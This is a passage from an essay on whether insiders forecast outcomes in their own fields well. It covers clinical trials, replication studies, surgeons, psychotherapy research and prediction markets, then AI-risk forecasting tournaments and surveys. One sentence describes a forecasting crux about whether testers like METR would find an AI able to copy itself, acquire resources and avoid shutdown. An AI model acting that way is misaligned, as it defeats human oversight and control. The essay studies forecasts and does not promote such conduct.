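| Brier score from the base rate | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

The base rates for the last row were 48.3% for a benefit, 54.0% for recruitment and 27.3% for timing. Investigators predicted their results no better than someone who always gave the base rate or always said 50%. They did much worse on recruitment and timing, which they might have been expected to know more about. More than half gave full recruitment at least a 90% chance.

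The investigators did know something about their own treatments. In a randomly chosen pair of trials, one that showed a benefit and one that didn't, the investigator of the successful trial had given the higher forecast about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guesswork. The figure was 64% for forecasts about recruitment and only 55% for forecasts about timing.

A Brier score equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors, so the first term shows how much of the score comes from optimism. Investigators overestimated the chance of a benefit by 16.3 percentage points on average, and 0.163² is about 0.03. With hindsight, subtracting 16.3 points from every forecast would have improved the score from 0.25 to about 0.22, slightly better than the base rate. The same correction would have brought the score for recruitment to about 0.25 and the score for timing to about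 0.17. These figures are rough because some corrected forecasts would fall below zero. The investigators' knowledge and optimism roughly cancelled out in their forecasts of results, as in the earlier invented example. They would have forecast timing better by ignoring their own plans and using the historical rate.

Only 16.7% of the investigators replied, although their publication records were similar to those of the investigators who didn't. Nobody paid them for accuracy, and nearly all the forecasts were multiples of five, so many may have answered quickly. Some may also have felt that they should sound confident about a trial they were running, which would make part of the gap strategic reporting.

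Another possible cause is a misunderstanding of statistics. About a fifth of investigators were at least 90% sure of a significant benefit. But researchers often design a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect they hope for, so even if the treatment works that well, one such trial in five will miss it.

No outsiders forecast the same trials, so the study shows that investigators were optimistic but not that their stake in the trials was the cause. Benjamin and colleagues describe a smaller study that did compare insiders' and outsiders' forecasts, for three neurology trials. The trials' co-investigators were no more optimistic about the treatments than independent experts were. Three trials are very few, and a co-investigator usually has less to lose than the person in charge, but the result counts against the idea that involvement in a trial is enough to raise a forecast.

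### Assumptions in trial designs

Researchers also make a forecast of sorts when they work out how many patients a trial needs. In a heart trial, for example, they must assume how many untreated patients will have a heart attack and how far the treatment will reduce that number. *Accuracy of Event Rate and Effect Size Estimation in Major Cardiovascular Trials* (Olivier, Struß and colleagues, 2024) compared these assumptions with the results of 344 trials published in three leading medical journals between 2010 and 2019. In 82% of the 263 trials designed to show that one treatment was better than another, the researchers had overestimated the treatment's effect. The median reduction in risk was assumed to be roughly 28% but turned out to be roughly 9%.

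Assuming a large effect makes a trial look feasible. In the median trial, investigators expected 11% of patients in the comparison group to have the event, and 9% did. For a 90% chance of detecting the effect, a trial would need about 1,900 patients in each group on the assumed figures, but about 25,000 on the actual ones. A team that can't recruit 50,000 people has a reason to write down the larger effect, whatever it privately expects.

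Olivier and colleagues regard the estimates as sincere, though no justification was given for the assumed effect in 57% of the trials. Sincere researchers could well overestimate effects, because they tend to test treatments that looked good in earlier, smaller studies, and some of those treatments looked good by luck. Selection produces optimism here as it does among stock analysts. The overestimates also appeared in every subgroup examined, including industry-sponsored trials and trials with only non-profit funding, so if a stake in the results contributed to them, it was not just a company's profits.

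Rastogi and colleagues found that researchers who submitted papers to a machine-learning conference also overestimated their chances of acceptance.

### Forecasting other people's results

Researchers who forecast the result of a stranger's experiment gain little if it succeeds, but they still have a stake in their field's reputation. For *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017), Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman asked 138 cancer researchers and 58 trainees about six published mouse experiments that other laboratories were repeating. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a repeat would again find a statistically significant effect, and a 50% chance that it would reproduce the effect's size. Results from five of the repeats were available when the study was published, and none had succeeded on either measure.

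The researchers' average Brier score was 0.55 for significance and 0.26 for effect size. When every replication fails, the Brier score for each forecast is the square of the predicted probability, so the more pessimistic forecaster always scores better. Nobody can tell from five failures whether a researcher who scored well had good judgment or was simply pessimistic about every study. Critics also questioned whether the replications had followed the original methods, and experts deemed two of them uninterpretable. Some of the researchers' optimism may therefore have been about how easy the experiments were to repeat, rather than whether the original findings were true.

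On the three experiments that both groups forecast, researchers predicted significance more accurately than trainees, scoring 0.43 compared with 0.51 (lower is better). Researchers whose work other scientists cited more were also slightly more accurate. But researchers did slightly worse on experiments close to their own work (0.61, compared with 0.52 on the others, a difference that could be chance), and the most confident did worst. People may trust research that resembles their own too much, or they may be too suspicious of other research, a suspicion that happened to make their forecasts more accurate in this case.

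*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) covers many more outcomes. It reanalyses forecasts that 640 behavioural scientists made for five research projects. Three of the projects concerned nudges, which are small changes in how people receive a choice or a reminder, and one concerned repeats of published psychology studies.

| Forecast | Forecasters | Average forecast | Average result |
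|---|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits per week from a nudge | 90 | 2.5 | about 0.2 |
| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people from text messages | 24 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Extra people per 100 doing what a nudge encouraged | 237 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Chance that a repeat of a psychology study would succeed | 76 | 54% | 32% |

In the fifth project, 213 economists forecast how hard people would work at alternately pressing two keys under different rewards. People typically scored about 2,000 points. The economists expected a two-week delay in payment to lower scores by 71 points, but the actual drop was 25.

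Bowen compared the scientists' forecasts with very simple rules. Someone who assumed that no nudge had any effect would have made smaller errors than the scientists in all three nudge projects. On the psychology repeats, the scientists' Brier score was 0.31, the same as for someone who assumed that all published psychology was false and gave each repeat a 2.5% chance of succeeding. Assuming that nothing works scores well when real effects are small, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two nudges. But all five groups overestimated how well their science works, and random errors would not all have gone in the same direction.

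For the third row of the table, Bowen could also check whether experience helped. Scientists who had never run a nudge trial overestimated the effect by about 3.6 percentage points, while those who had run more than five overestimated it by 2.2. This difference could be due to chance, and even the most experienced group expected more than twice the average real effect.

Bowen leaves open whether the general public would have made the same mistake, but in one later case it did. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 3.66 million customers of an American pharmacy chain. Some got text messages reminding them to have a COVID-19 booster, some got a reminder and the offer of a free ride to the pharmacy, and some got nothing. Both laypeople and behavioural scientists with doctorates expected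 the free rides to raise vaccination more than the other messages. The basic reminder raised it by 1.01 percentage points within 30 days, and the reminder with a free ride by 0.97.

The laypeople had no career in behavioural science to protect. Free transport sounds like a good idea, and both groups seem to have found it more convincing than they should have. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2024), beginners and more experienced participants also did about equally well. Both groups beat chance on most measures, but their forecasts were only weakly correlated with the outcomes. Across 29 claims, the correlation was 0.18 for beginners and 0.25 for the more experienced participants, and both could be due to chance.

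### Patients who hope for a cure

Some outsiders have more at stake in research than the people who do it. Kane, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Patient and Expert Perceptions of the Attainment of Research Milestones*, asked 256 patients with Parkinson's disease and 249 experts about 11 possible advances, such as the approval of a gene therapy. If research goes slowly, an expert may lose a grant, but a patient's disease gets worse. The experts should be more hopeful if belonging to a field makes people optimistic, and the patients should be more hopeful if a personal stake does.

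On average, the patients thought nine of the 11 advances were more likely to happen within six years than the experts did, but the average difference across all 11 was only about 4 percentage points. Kane and colleagues had decided beforehand that a difference of less than 10 points would hardly matter to a patient's decisions, and only one advance, a successful trial of exercise therapy, exceeded that threshold.

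The gap was much wider on four further questions, which asked whether particular kinds of trial would have positive results.

| Kind of trial | Patients | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment chosen by a patient's genes | 56% | 45% |
| Cells grown from stem cells | 59% | 40% |
| Trial using a new brain-imaging agent | 63% | 50% |
| Drug for mild memory and thinking problems | 60% | 40% |

Hope or knowledge may explain these differences. Some patients may have used a high number to express hope, as the people who guessed "marked" in the card game may have done. Patients may also not realise how often trials fail, and those with postgraduate degrees gave lower forecasts, closer to the experts'. The patients were unusually well informed, since they came from the mailing list of a Parkinson's research foundation. The trial questions also used a simpler format than the others, which could have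 affected the answers.

Kane and colleagues compared the forecasts with each other and not with outcomes, so the patients could turn out to be right. Still, the comparison counts against assuming that outsiders are disinterested, because replacing the experts with these patients would have made the forecasts more hopeful.

### Doctors and therapists who favour their own treatment

Medical specialists have a more obvious professional stake because they earn their living from particular treatments. Fowler and colleagues (2000) reported that urologists, who operate on prostate cancer, and radiation oncologists, who treat it with radiation, each tended to favour the treatment they provide. Both groups know the disease well, but a patient could get different expert advice depending on which specialist he is referred to.

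In *Surgeon Preferences and Outcome Predictions for Displaced Distal Radius Fractures*, Burgert, ter Meulen and colleagues (2026) showed 151 Dutch surgeons and trainees the X-rays and medical details of 16 elderly people with broken wrists, all from a trial that had randomly assigned patients to surgery or a plaster cast. The surgeons didn't know which treatment each patient had received, and forecast the result of both. They expected a good result from 46% of the operations and 18% of the casts, and a poor result from 2% of the operations and 30% of the casts.

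Only the forecast for the treatment a patient received could be checked, and 51.5% of these were correct, about the same as random guessing. Hand and wrist specialists got 52.0% right and the others 51.2%. The surgeons correctly identified 85% of the patients who did badly in a cast, but mainly because they expected nearly everyone in a cast to do badly. They identified only 22% of those who did well.

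The study doesn't show that surgeons overrate surgery in general. Burgert and colleagues chose the four best and four worst recoveries from each treatment, so the 16 cases aren't evidence of how the two treatments usually compare. The surgeons also hadn't met the patients, and they use casts themselves. They preferred surgery in only 56% of cases, so they didn't favor it automatically. A group of physiotherapists forecasting the same recoveries would have made a useful comparison.

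Psychotherapy researchers can affect a trial's result as well as forecast it. They often test a therapy that they invented or teach, and this research allegiance may influence how they train the therapists or which alternative they compare it with. In *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015) looked for such an influence in 240 trials from 30 meta-analyses, each of which pooled several trials on one question. Within each meta-analysis, they separated trials whose authors had a tie to the therapy, such as having developed it or trained the therapists, from those whose authors had none.

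The difference was a relative odds ratio of 1.31 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). An odds ratio divides the odds of recovery with the therapy by the odds without it, and a relative odds ratio divides one odds ratio by another. Suppose 30% of untreated patients recover, and researchers with no allegiance to the therapy find that it doubles the odds, raising recovery to 46%. Researchers with an allegiance would then typically find that it multiplies the odds by 2.62, raising recovery to 53%.

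The effect was uneven, and in 12 of the 30 meta-analyses the trials without allegiance had the better results. The relative odds ratio reached 2.39 where a researcher had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists. But for cognitive behavioural therapy, the subject of most of the meta-analyses, it was 1.07, and the data were compatible with no effect. The ratio was 1.54 in trials that didn't check whether therapists delivered the therapy as intended, and 0.99 in those that did. This could mean that checking removes the bias, though the two estimates are too imprecise to be sure they differ.

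Lundh, Petersson and Wolgast (2016), in *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research*, point out that researchers' allegiance to a therapy may follow from good results instead of causing them. Researchers may prefer a therapy because they have seen it succeed in earlier trials, and then get good results with it again because it works.

This reply is stronger against studies that compare one therapy with another than against Dragioti and colleagues, who compared trials within the same meta-analysis. A therapy that works well in general should also do well in trials run by researchers with no allegiance to it. But a therapy's inventor may deliver it better than anyone else, in which case the larger effect is real, although patients elsewhere may not get it.

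Lundh and colleagues also cite evidence of bias from Munder and colleagues' meta-analysis of 79 direct comparisons of treatments for depression and post-traumatic stress. Researchers with a clear favourite were more likely to compare it with a less credible treatment. Allegiance was also more strongly linked to results in trials with weaker methods, which shouldn't happen if allegiance only reflected which therapies work. However, Dragioti and colleagues found no sign of a larger effect in their low-quality trials, so the evidence on this point conflicts. Trials that supporters of rival therapies run together would be a better test.

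Allegiance also makes forecasts harder to score, because the forecaster helps produce the outcome. Someone who gives their own therapy a 70% chance of success and then tests it against a weak alternative may turn out to be perfectly calibrated because the weak comparison made success more likely.

### Whether observers do better

One remedy is to ask someone who isn't involved. Research on the planning fallacy supports this. People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks took longer. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments that compare people's forecasts of their own behaviour with forecasts of other people's. In the original planning-fallacy studies, observers who read about another person's task expected it to take longer than that person did, and paid more attention to how similar tasks had gone. In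 other experiments, students' peers predicted their exam scores less optimistically and more accurately than the students themselves did. People also overestimated how generously they would behave, but their predictions of others' generosity were roughly accurate.

Chen and colleagues then tested observers outside the laboratory. On the website Manifold, users bet play money on questions that other users post, and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. Many users post questions about themselves, such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday. Chen and colleagues collected 6,150 of these questions from 1,660 people and compared them with questions about outside events, such as elections.

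The crowd was too optimistic on personal questions. Final prices implied that 49.4% of them would end in a yes, but 45.0% did. For questions about outside events, the gap was 0.9 percentage points. Personal questions priced at 50% ended in a yes about 39% of the time, compared with 47% for outside events.

This optimism didn't come from the people who posted the questions, since almost all the questions opened at 50%. During the first day, observers lowered the prices of outside events by 4.5 points on average, towards the rate at which such events happen. They lowered the prices of people's goals by only 0.8 points, although fewer than half of the goals succeeded. When the person with the goal never placed a bet, observers raised the price slightly.

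One explanation is that observers want the person to succeed. This fits the finding that questions about unwanted outcomes, such as falling ill or breaking a streak, weren't overpriced. But users who had dealt with the person before bet no differently from strangers, although friends would presumably be the most loyal. The other explanation is that observers know little beyond the person's plan. They don't know how often the person abandons diets, and they may not consider how often people in general do. Chen and colleagues' data can't separate the two explanations.

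Bets by the people the questions were about accounted for 38% of the total movement of prices towards the right answer, compared with 9% for bets by users who had posted questions about outside events. Most of their advantage came near the end, when they could see how things were going. They also usually controlled the outcome and reported it, so by then they had little risk of losing.

The crowd's error of 4.4 points isn't really comparable with the trial investigators' errors of 16 to 59 points, because a final price reflects news up to the deadline, while the investigators made their forecasts at the start of their trials. Chen and colleagues also didn't ask people to forecast their own success separately, so those people may have been more optimistic than the crowd. The markets do show that observers with no part in a plan can still overrate it, even when they gain from being right. In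 the planning-fallacy experiments, observers did better partly because they thought about past behaviour. An outside reviewer who reads only a project's proposal is in much the same position as Manifold's users.

### One's own project and one's field

Most of the clearest evidence of optimism concerns people's own projects, and people can be too optimistic about those without being wrong about their field as a whole. Suppose 100 investigators each run a trial with a 43% chance of success, and each gives their own trial 60% and everyone else's 43%. Their forecasts for their own trials add up to 60 successes, but each of them would forecast about 43 successes across all 100 trials, which is right. The curriculum expert in Kahneman's story was likewise too optimistic about his own team, even though he knew how slow other teams had been.

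The medical studies offer weak evidence that researchers are more optimistic about their own trials than about others in their field. Experts on Parkinson's disease gave trials in their field a 40–50% chance of a positive result, close to the historical rate of 48.3% for trials in general. The investigators in the 2022 study gave their own trials a 59.6% chance. These were different people forecasting different trials, so the comparison is loose. A proper test would have the same researchers forecast the results of their own project and of a random sample of their colleagues' projects, then score both sets of forecasts.

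The evidence of bias about whole fields is weaker. Cancer researchers and behavioural scientists did overrate their fields' findings, but the cancer study had only five outcomes, and trainees and laypeople made similar mistakes in the studies that included them. We would expect this similarity if published results look more convincing than they are to everyone who reads them. Insiders' stake in their field may still add to the bias, but nobody can measure how much without a disinterested estimate for comparison.

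It matters what an insider is forecasting. If a laboratory says its own method will be ready in four years, readers have good reason to expect a delay, because there is a long record of similar forecasts failing. No comparable record exists for a laboratory's estimates of how hard the problem is for everybody. Its members may even be too pessimistic about the field, if they believe in their own method and underrate everyone else's.

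## AI specialists compared with outside forecasters

Researchers seldom ask insiders and outsiders the same questions about a whole field and later check who was right. They began doing so for AI in 2022, and some of the outcomes are now known.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2021, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research identified superforecasters, and the economist Ezra Karger planned a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. People who discussed such threats mostly quoted a few individuals' guesses, such as those in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock and Karger run with Josh Rosenberg, held the tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change.

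Karger explained the design to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts. Participants had to explain their forecasts throughout, and wrote more than five million words.

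The organisers set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to reward accurate short-range forecasts, using a scoring rule that favours honest answers, as the Brier score does. Participants also voted on which teammates had given the most useful explanations, and the winners got cash prizes. But a bonus in 2100 would motivate nobody, so for the long-range questions the organisers paid participants to predict what the superforecasters and the experts would say. In a separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people with this incentive did about as well as people whose pay depended on the true outcome, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. But that experiment used short-range questions, and the tournament's main figures for 2100 are the participants' own unpaid estimates.

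| Event by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Human extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about the same |
| Death of a tenth of humanity within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| The same, caused by AI | 12% | 2% |

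(For AI and nuclear war, the experts are those who specialise in that threat.)

Individual forecasts varied very widely around the medians. According to a comment under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the middle 90% of the tournament's forecasts of extinction by AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

Debate did little to resolve the disagreement. Before any discussion, the AI experts' median for extinction by AI was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. After debate, the gap had fallen from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, thought some were excellent and others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one recurring exchange, an expert would cite Ord's estimates and a superforecaster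 would reply that these were only one philosopher's opinion.

Even the experts' move from 6% to 3% may not reflect persuasion. Karger says news about AI safety at the time may have reassured them. Experts also dropped out at a rate of 51%, compared with 19% for superforecasters, according to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that dropout was a big problem for measuring changes of belief, though he doubted that it had much effect on the final medians.

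### Who the AI experts were

The tournament's organisers invited people in academic laboratories, companies and think tanks who had experience of thinking about one of the threats, so an AI expert was not necessarily a safety researcher. The organisers also asked their own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged which of them were experts.

Karger calls the experts a convenience sample. They were perhaps younger than the word "expert" suggests. Some also had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can with limited resources and now treats AI as one of the gravest threats. Across all fields, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

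These experts had different stakes. Someone who builds AI systems for a living gains if the public thinks those systems are safe, while someone at a think tank on catastrophic risks gains if the public thinks they are unsafe. The organisers have kept participants' employers confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a separate median for each kind of job.

Selection affected both sides of the comparison. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, so those who did may have been more worried than most superforecasters. Karger also suggests that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Both effects would make the gap in the tournament smaller than the real one, though recruiting through networks of people who already worry about such risks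 would make it larger.

### The AI Impacts survey

Surveys of everyone who publishes at particular conferences have a clearer sample, because readers at least know whom the researchers invited. AI Impacts, the research organisation where Katja Grace is lead researcher, had run two such surveys of AI researchers since 2016 when it published a third in January 2024. It had invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 answered, or 14%. Half of the respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. (This was the figure that made the Harvard audience's 50% look so high.)

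Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected researchers' objections to the survey. Some suspected that funding from effective altruist organisations had influenced the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to answer, objecting that many took the existential danger for granted and that some told respondents to assume that a machine better than people at every task would eventually exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered but later regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation and suspected that other busy, senior people had done the same.

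Grace replied that at least one survey should ask whether most AI researchers think the danger is real. She said her colleagues' opinions varied more than critics assumed, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction. The team had also invited more people from more conferences in response to criticism of its earlier surveys.

The funders' interests could have affected the survey's wording, but they gave the respondents no reason to exaggerate. Most people who publish at AI conferences work on making AI more capable, and they gain little if the public fears it. So if 5% is too high, the wording or the low response rate is a more likely cause than the respondents' careers. Dietterich's refusal may have made the result slightly more alarming, because it excluded someone who thought the survey was alarmist. The survey is now mainly useful as a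 record of what AI researchers thought in 2023.

### How far a stake could explain the gap

In the tournament, the experts were more worried about AI than the superforecasters were, as one would expect if people exaggerate the importance of their own subject. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. A career in AI gives nobody a reason to exaggerate the danger of nuclear war, so part of the disagreement probably comes from different general beliefs about how fragile the world is. People who think it is fragile may be more likely to become experts on threats to humanity, which would be selection rather than motivated reasoning. The correlation may also be justified, since someone who expects AI to help people make weapons should expect more danger from pathogens as well.

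The two groups agreed about asteroids and other natural disasters, for which scientists have a long record. This fits Kunda's view that people can believe what they want only as far as the evidence allows. It also fits an honest disagreement between people with different priors, since good data would bring their forecasts together. Field found that the AI experts who were least worried also knew the safety literature least, which suggests that a difference in knowledge is a further cause.

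The tournament's organisers suspect a form of motivated reasoning. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that four months of paid discussion should have changed participants' forecasts if they were weighing the evidence as Bayesians should. The continued disagreement is easier to explain if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and did so more freely when they would not soon be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. In support, the organisers report that the participants most convinced of the danger from AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. Those participants also overestimated how worried other people were about AI in the long run.

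The earlier model of belief with a stake predicts this pattern, because a forecast about 2024 will probably be checked, while one about 2100 almost certainly won't be. But a person with no stake could show the same pattern if they think the danger will come from systems that nobody has built yet. They should roughly agree with others about the next two years and be much more pessimistic about the next eighty. The stake explanation would also apply to the superforecasters, since nobody will soon check their 0.38% forecast either.

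Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. If this skill shows good judgment, that is a reason to trust the lower estimates. But the Forecasting Research Institute notes that superforecasters did better on this task only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a fairly small community and have spent years discussing forecasts together, so they would know one another's opinions whether or not those opinions were right.

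Most people have no career in AI or forecasting, but the public's estimates may be too unstable to help in comparing the two groups in the tournament. The organisers surveyed several hundred people online, whose median estimate for extinction by AI was 2%, between those of the two groups. When the organisers showed the same people the known odds of eight or ten rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million.

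One change in how the organisers asked the question altered the answer by a factor of 600,000, while the gap between experts and superforecasters was a factor of eight. In a follow-up, the organisers removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest number left. They may have just meant "very unlikely". Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a *New York Times* podcast that she was an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at perhaps 15%. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities than the public, but when Karger gave the interview nobody had tested them in the same way. Without such a test, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from different beliefs and how much from different ways of using small numbers.

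### Scores for 38 questions

The tournament also included questions about the following few years. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores. Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI than actually occurred.

| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
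|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam in many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

In 2022, AI experts forecast faster progress than superforecasters did, but progress was faster than even the experts expected. Specialists gain from persuading people that AI is advancing quickly, so a sceptical reader might have adjusted their forecasts downward. This would have made the forecasts less accurate, because any upward bias from the experts' interests was smaller than the progress they failed to foresee.

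These four results are weaker evidence than they look, because rapid progress in language models drove most or all of them. Someone who foresaw that trend would have done well on every question, and so would someone who was enthusiastic about AI for bad reasons. The results are therefore better treated as one surprise than as four, and on any single question the experts' probability was only two to four times the superforecasters'. The full set of outcomes would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters', but only if the questions were independent.

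Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost about $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among the superforecasters and $3.50 among the experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

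In both fields, the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. A fixed discount for insiders' enthusiasm would therefore have improved the experts' climate forecasts and worsened their AI forecasts. Halving the experts' numbers would have lowered their forecast of captured carbon to 0.30 million tonnes, which is closer to the truth but still thirty times too high. It would also have lowered the average probability they gave the AI results to 12.3%, nearly as low as the superforecasters'.

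These results fit the idea that people who work on a technology, or follow it closely, tend to believe in it. They don't show that having a stake in the technology causes this belief, because people also choose to study technologies they find promising. They are also little evidence about alignment, since a person may be right that AI will advance quickly but wrong about how dangerous that is. In the tournament, the groups disagreed far less about the technology than about its consequences. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, as the organisers defined it, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2–3%.

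Over all 38 questions, experts forecasting within their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The difference between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have placed them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. As with the clinical investigators, the experts' knowledge may have improved their forecasts about as much as their stake in the field distorted them. It is also possible that neither mattered much on these questions.

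Two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant. This was partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Combining forecasts also couldn't correct the errors on AI, because both groups had erred in the same direction.

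The organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-range risk were all close to zero. A reader therefore can't use the accuracy results to dismiss either the worried participants or the calm ones. But the results are weak evidence that the two groups are equally right about 2100, because there were only thirty-eight questions, and skill at predicting test scores two years ahead may have little to do with skill at predicting what societies will do with powerful machines.

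### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The deadlock may have arisen because the tournament covered too many subjects for anyone to argue about AI properly. So in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and gave them eight weeks to find out why. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on a shared account of their disagreement. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by other effective altruists.

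The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so their numbers don't show what insiders and outsiders in general believe. The event they discussed was slightly broader than extinction, because it included a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median probability for such a catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

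Lack of effort and misunderstanding don't explain why the two sides changed their forecasts so little. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Some of the changes had nothing to do with the debate. Of six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had been paying more attention to the danger since OpenAI released GPT-4.

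The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, that would resolve by 2030. The best they found was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

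That figure is very small partly because people who expected the evidence to raise their estimate on average would have raised it already. Suppose a worried person at 20% thinks there is a 40% chance that testers will find these abilities, and would move to 29% if they did and 14% if they didn't. A sceptic at 0.1% thinks the chance is 1%, and would move to 1% if they did. If the testers find nothing, the gap narrows from about 20 points to 14. If they find the abilities, it widens to 28, even though both people have become more worried. The expected gap is about 19.5 points if the worried person's 40% is right, and about 14 if the sceptic's 1% is.

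The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants mostly chose questions about alignment and alignment research. The sceptics chose questions about lethal technologies and AI systems actually seeking power, because they distrusted long theoretical arguments but said demonstrations would change their minds. The speed of AI progress and its near-term effect on the economy, which take up much of the public debate, mattered surprisingly little to either group.

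Both groups expected powerful AI, able to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, to arrive by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned participants 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everybody, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and the concerned group from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

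The gap nearly disappeared when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low wellbeing. The concerned group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. Many sceptics regarded their own forecasts of catastrophe as worryingly high, and one thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying warranted the same policies as a 25% chance.

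This makes it harder to describe either side as protecting a comfortable belief, since a person who wanted to dismiss the danger would hardly give it a 30% chance. The remaining disagreement is mostly about timing, which matters a great deal to a career in safety research. Donors will pay for that research now if the danger is twenty years away, but probably not if it is four hundred years away. The concerned group's interests could therefore have affected its forecast of the timing, although the arguments about how fast AI will advance could have led to the same forecast on their own.

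The institute mentions motivated reasoning and intuitions that are hard to put into words as possible reasons for the deadlock. It also found that both groups would learn a great deal from whether their own peers became more or less worried by 2030. It thinks this is mainly because people expect trusted colleagues to change their minds only for a good reason. If so, members of each group could wait years for one another to change their minds.

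### New tests and the questions left for 2030

Superforecasters now have a more direct stake in AI, because AI systems compete with them. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes headlines about AI's results on a forecasting benchmark. It reports that superforecasters still lead the overall ranking, and that on questions drawn from prediction markets they are "almost 50% more accurate" than the best AI entrant, with scores of 0.40 and 0.59. Lower scores are better, so the same gap could be described as a score about a third lower. The company may be right that the questions resolved so far suit machines. But its business depends on human forecasters remaining useful, so superforecasters are no longer disinterested judges of how quickly AI will improve, if they ever were. The benchmark compares superforecasters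 with AI systems, not with AI specialists, so it doesn't settle whether superforecasters or specialists forecast AI better.

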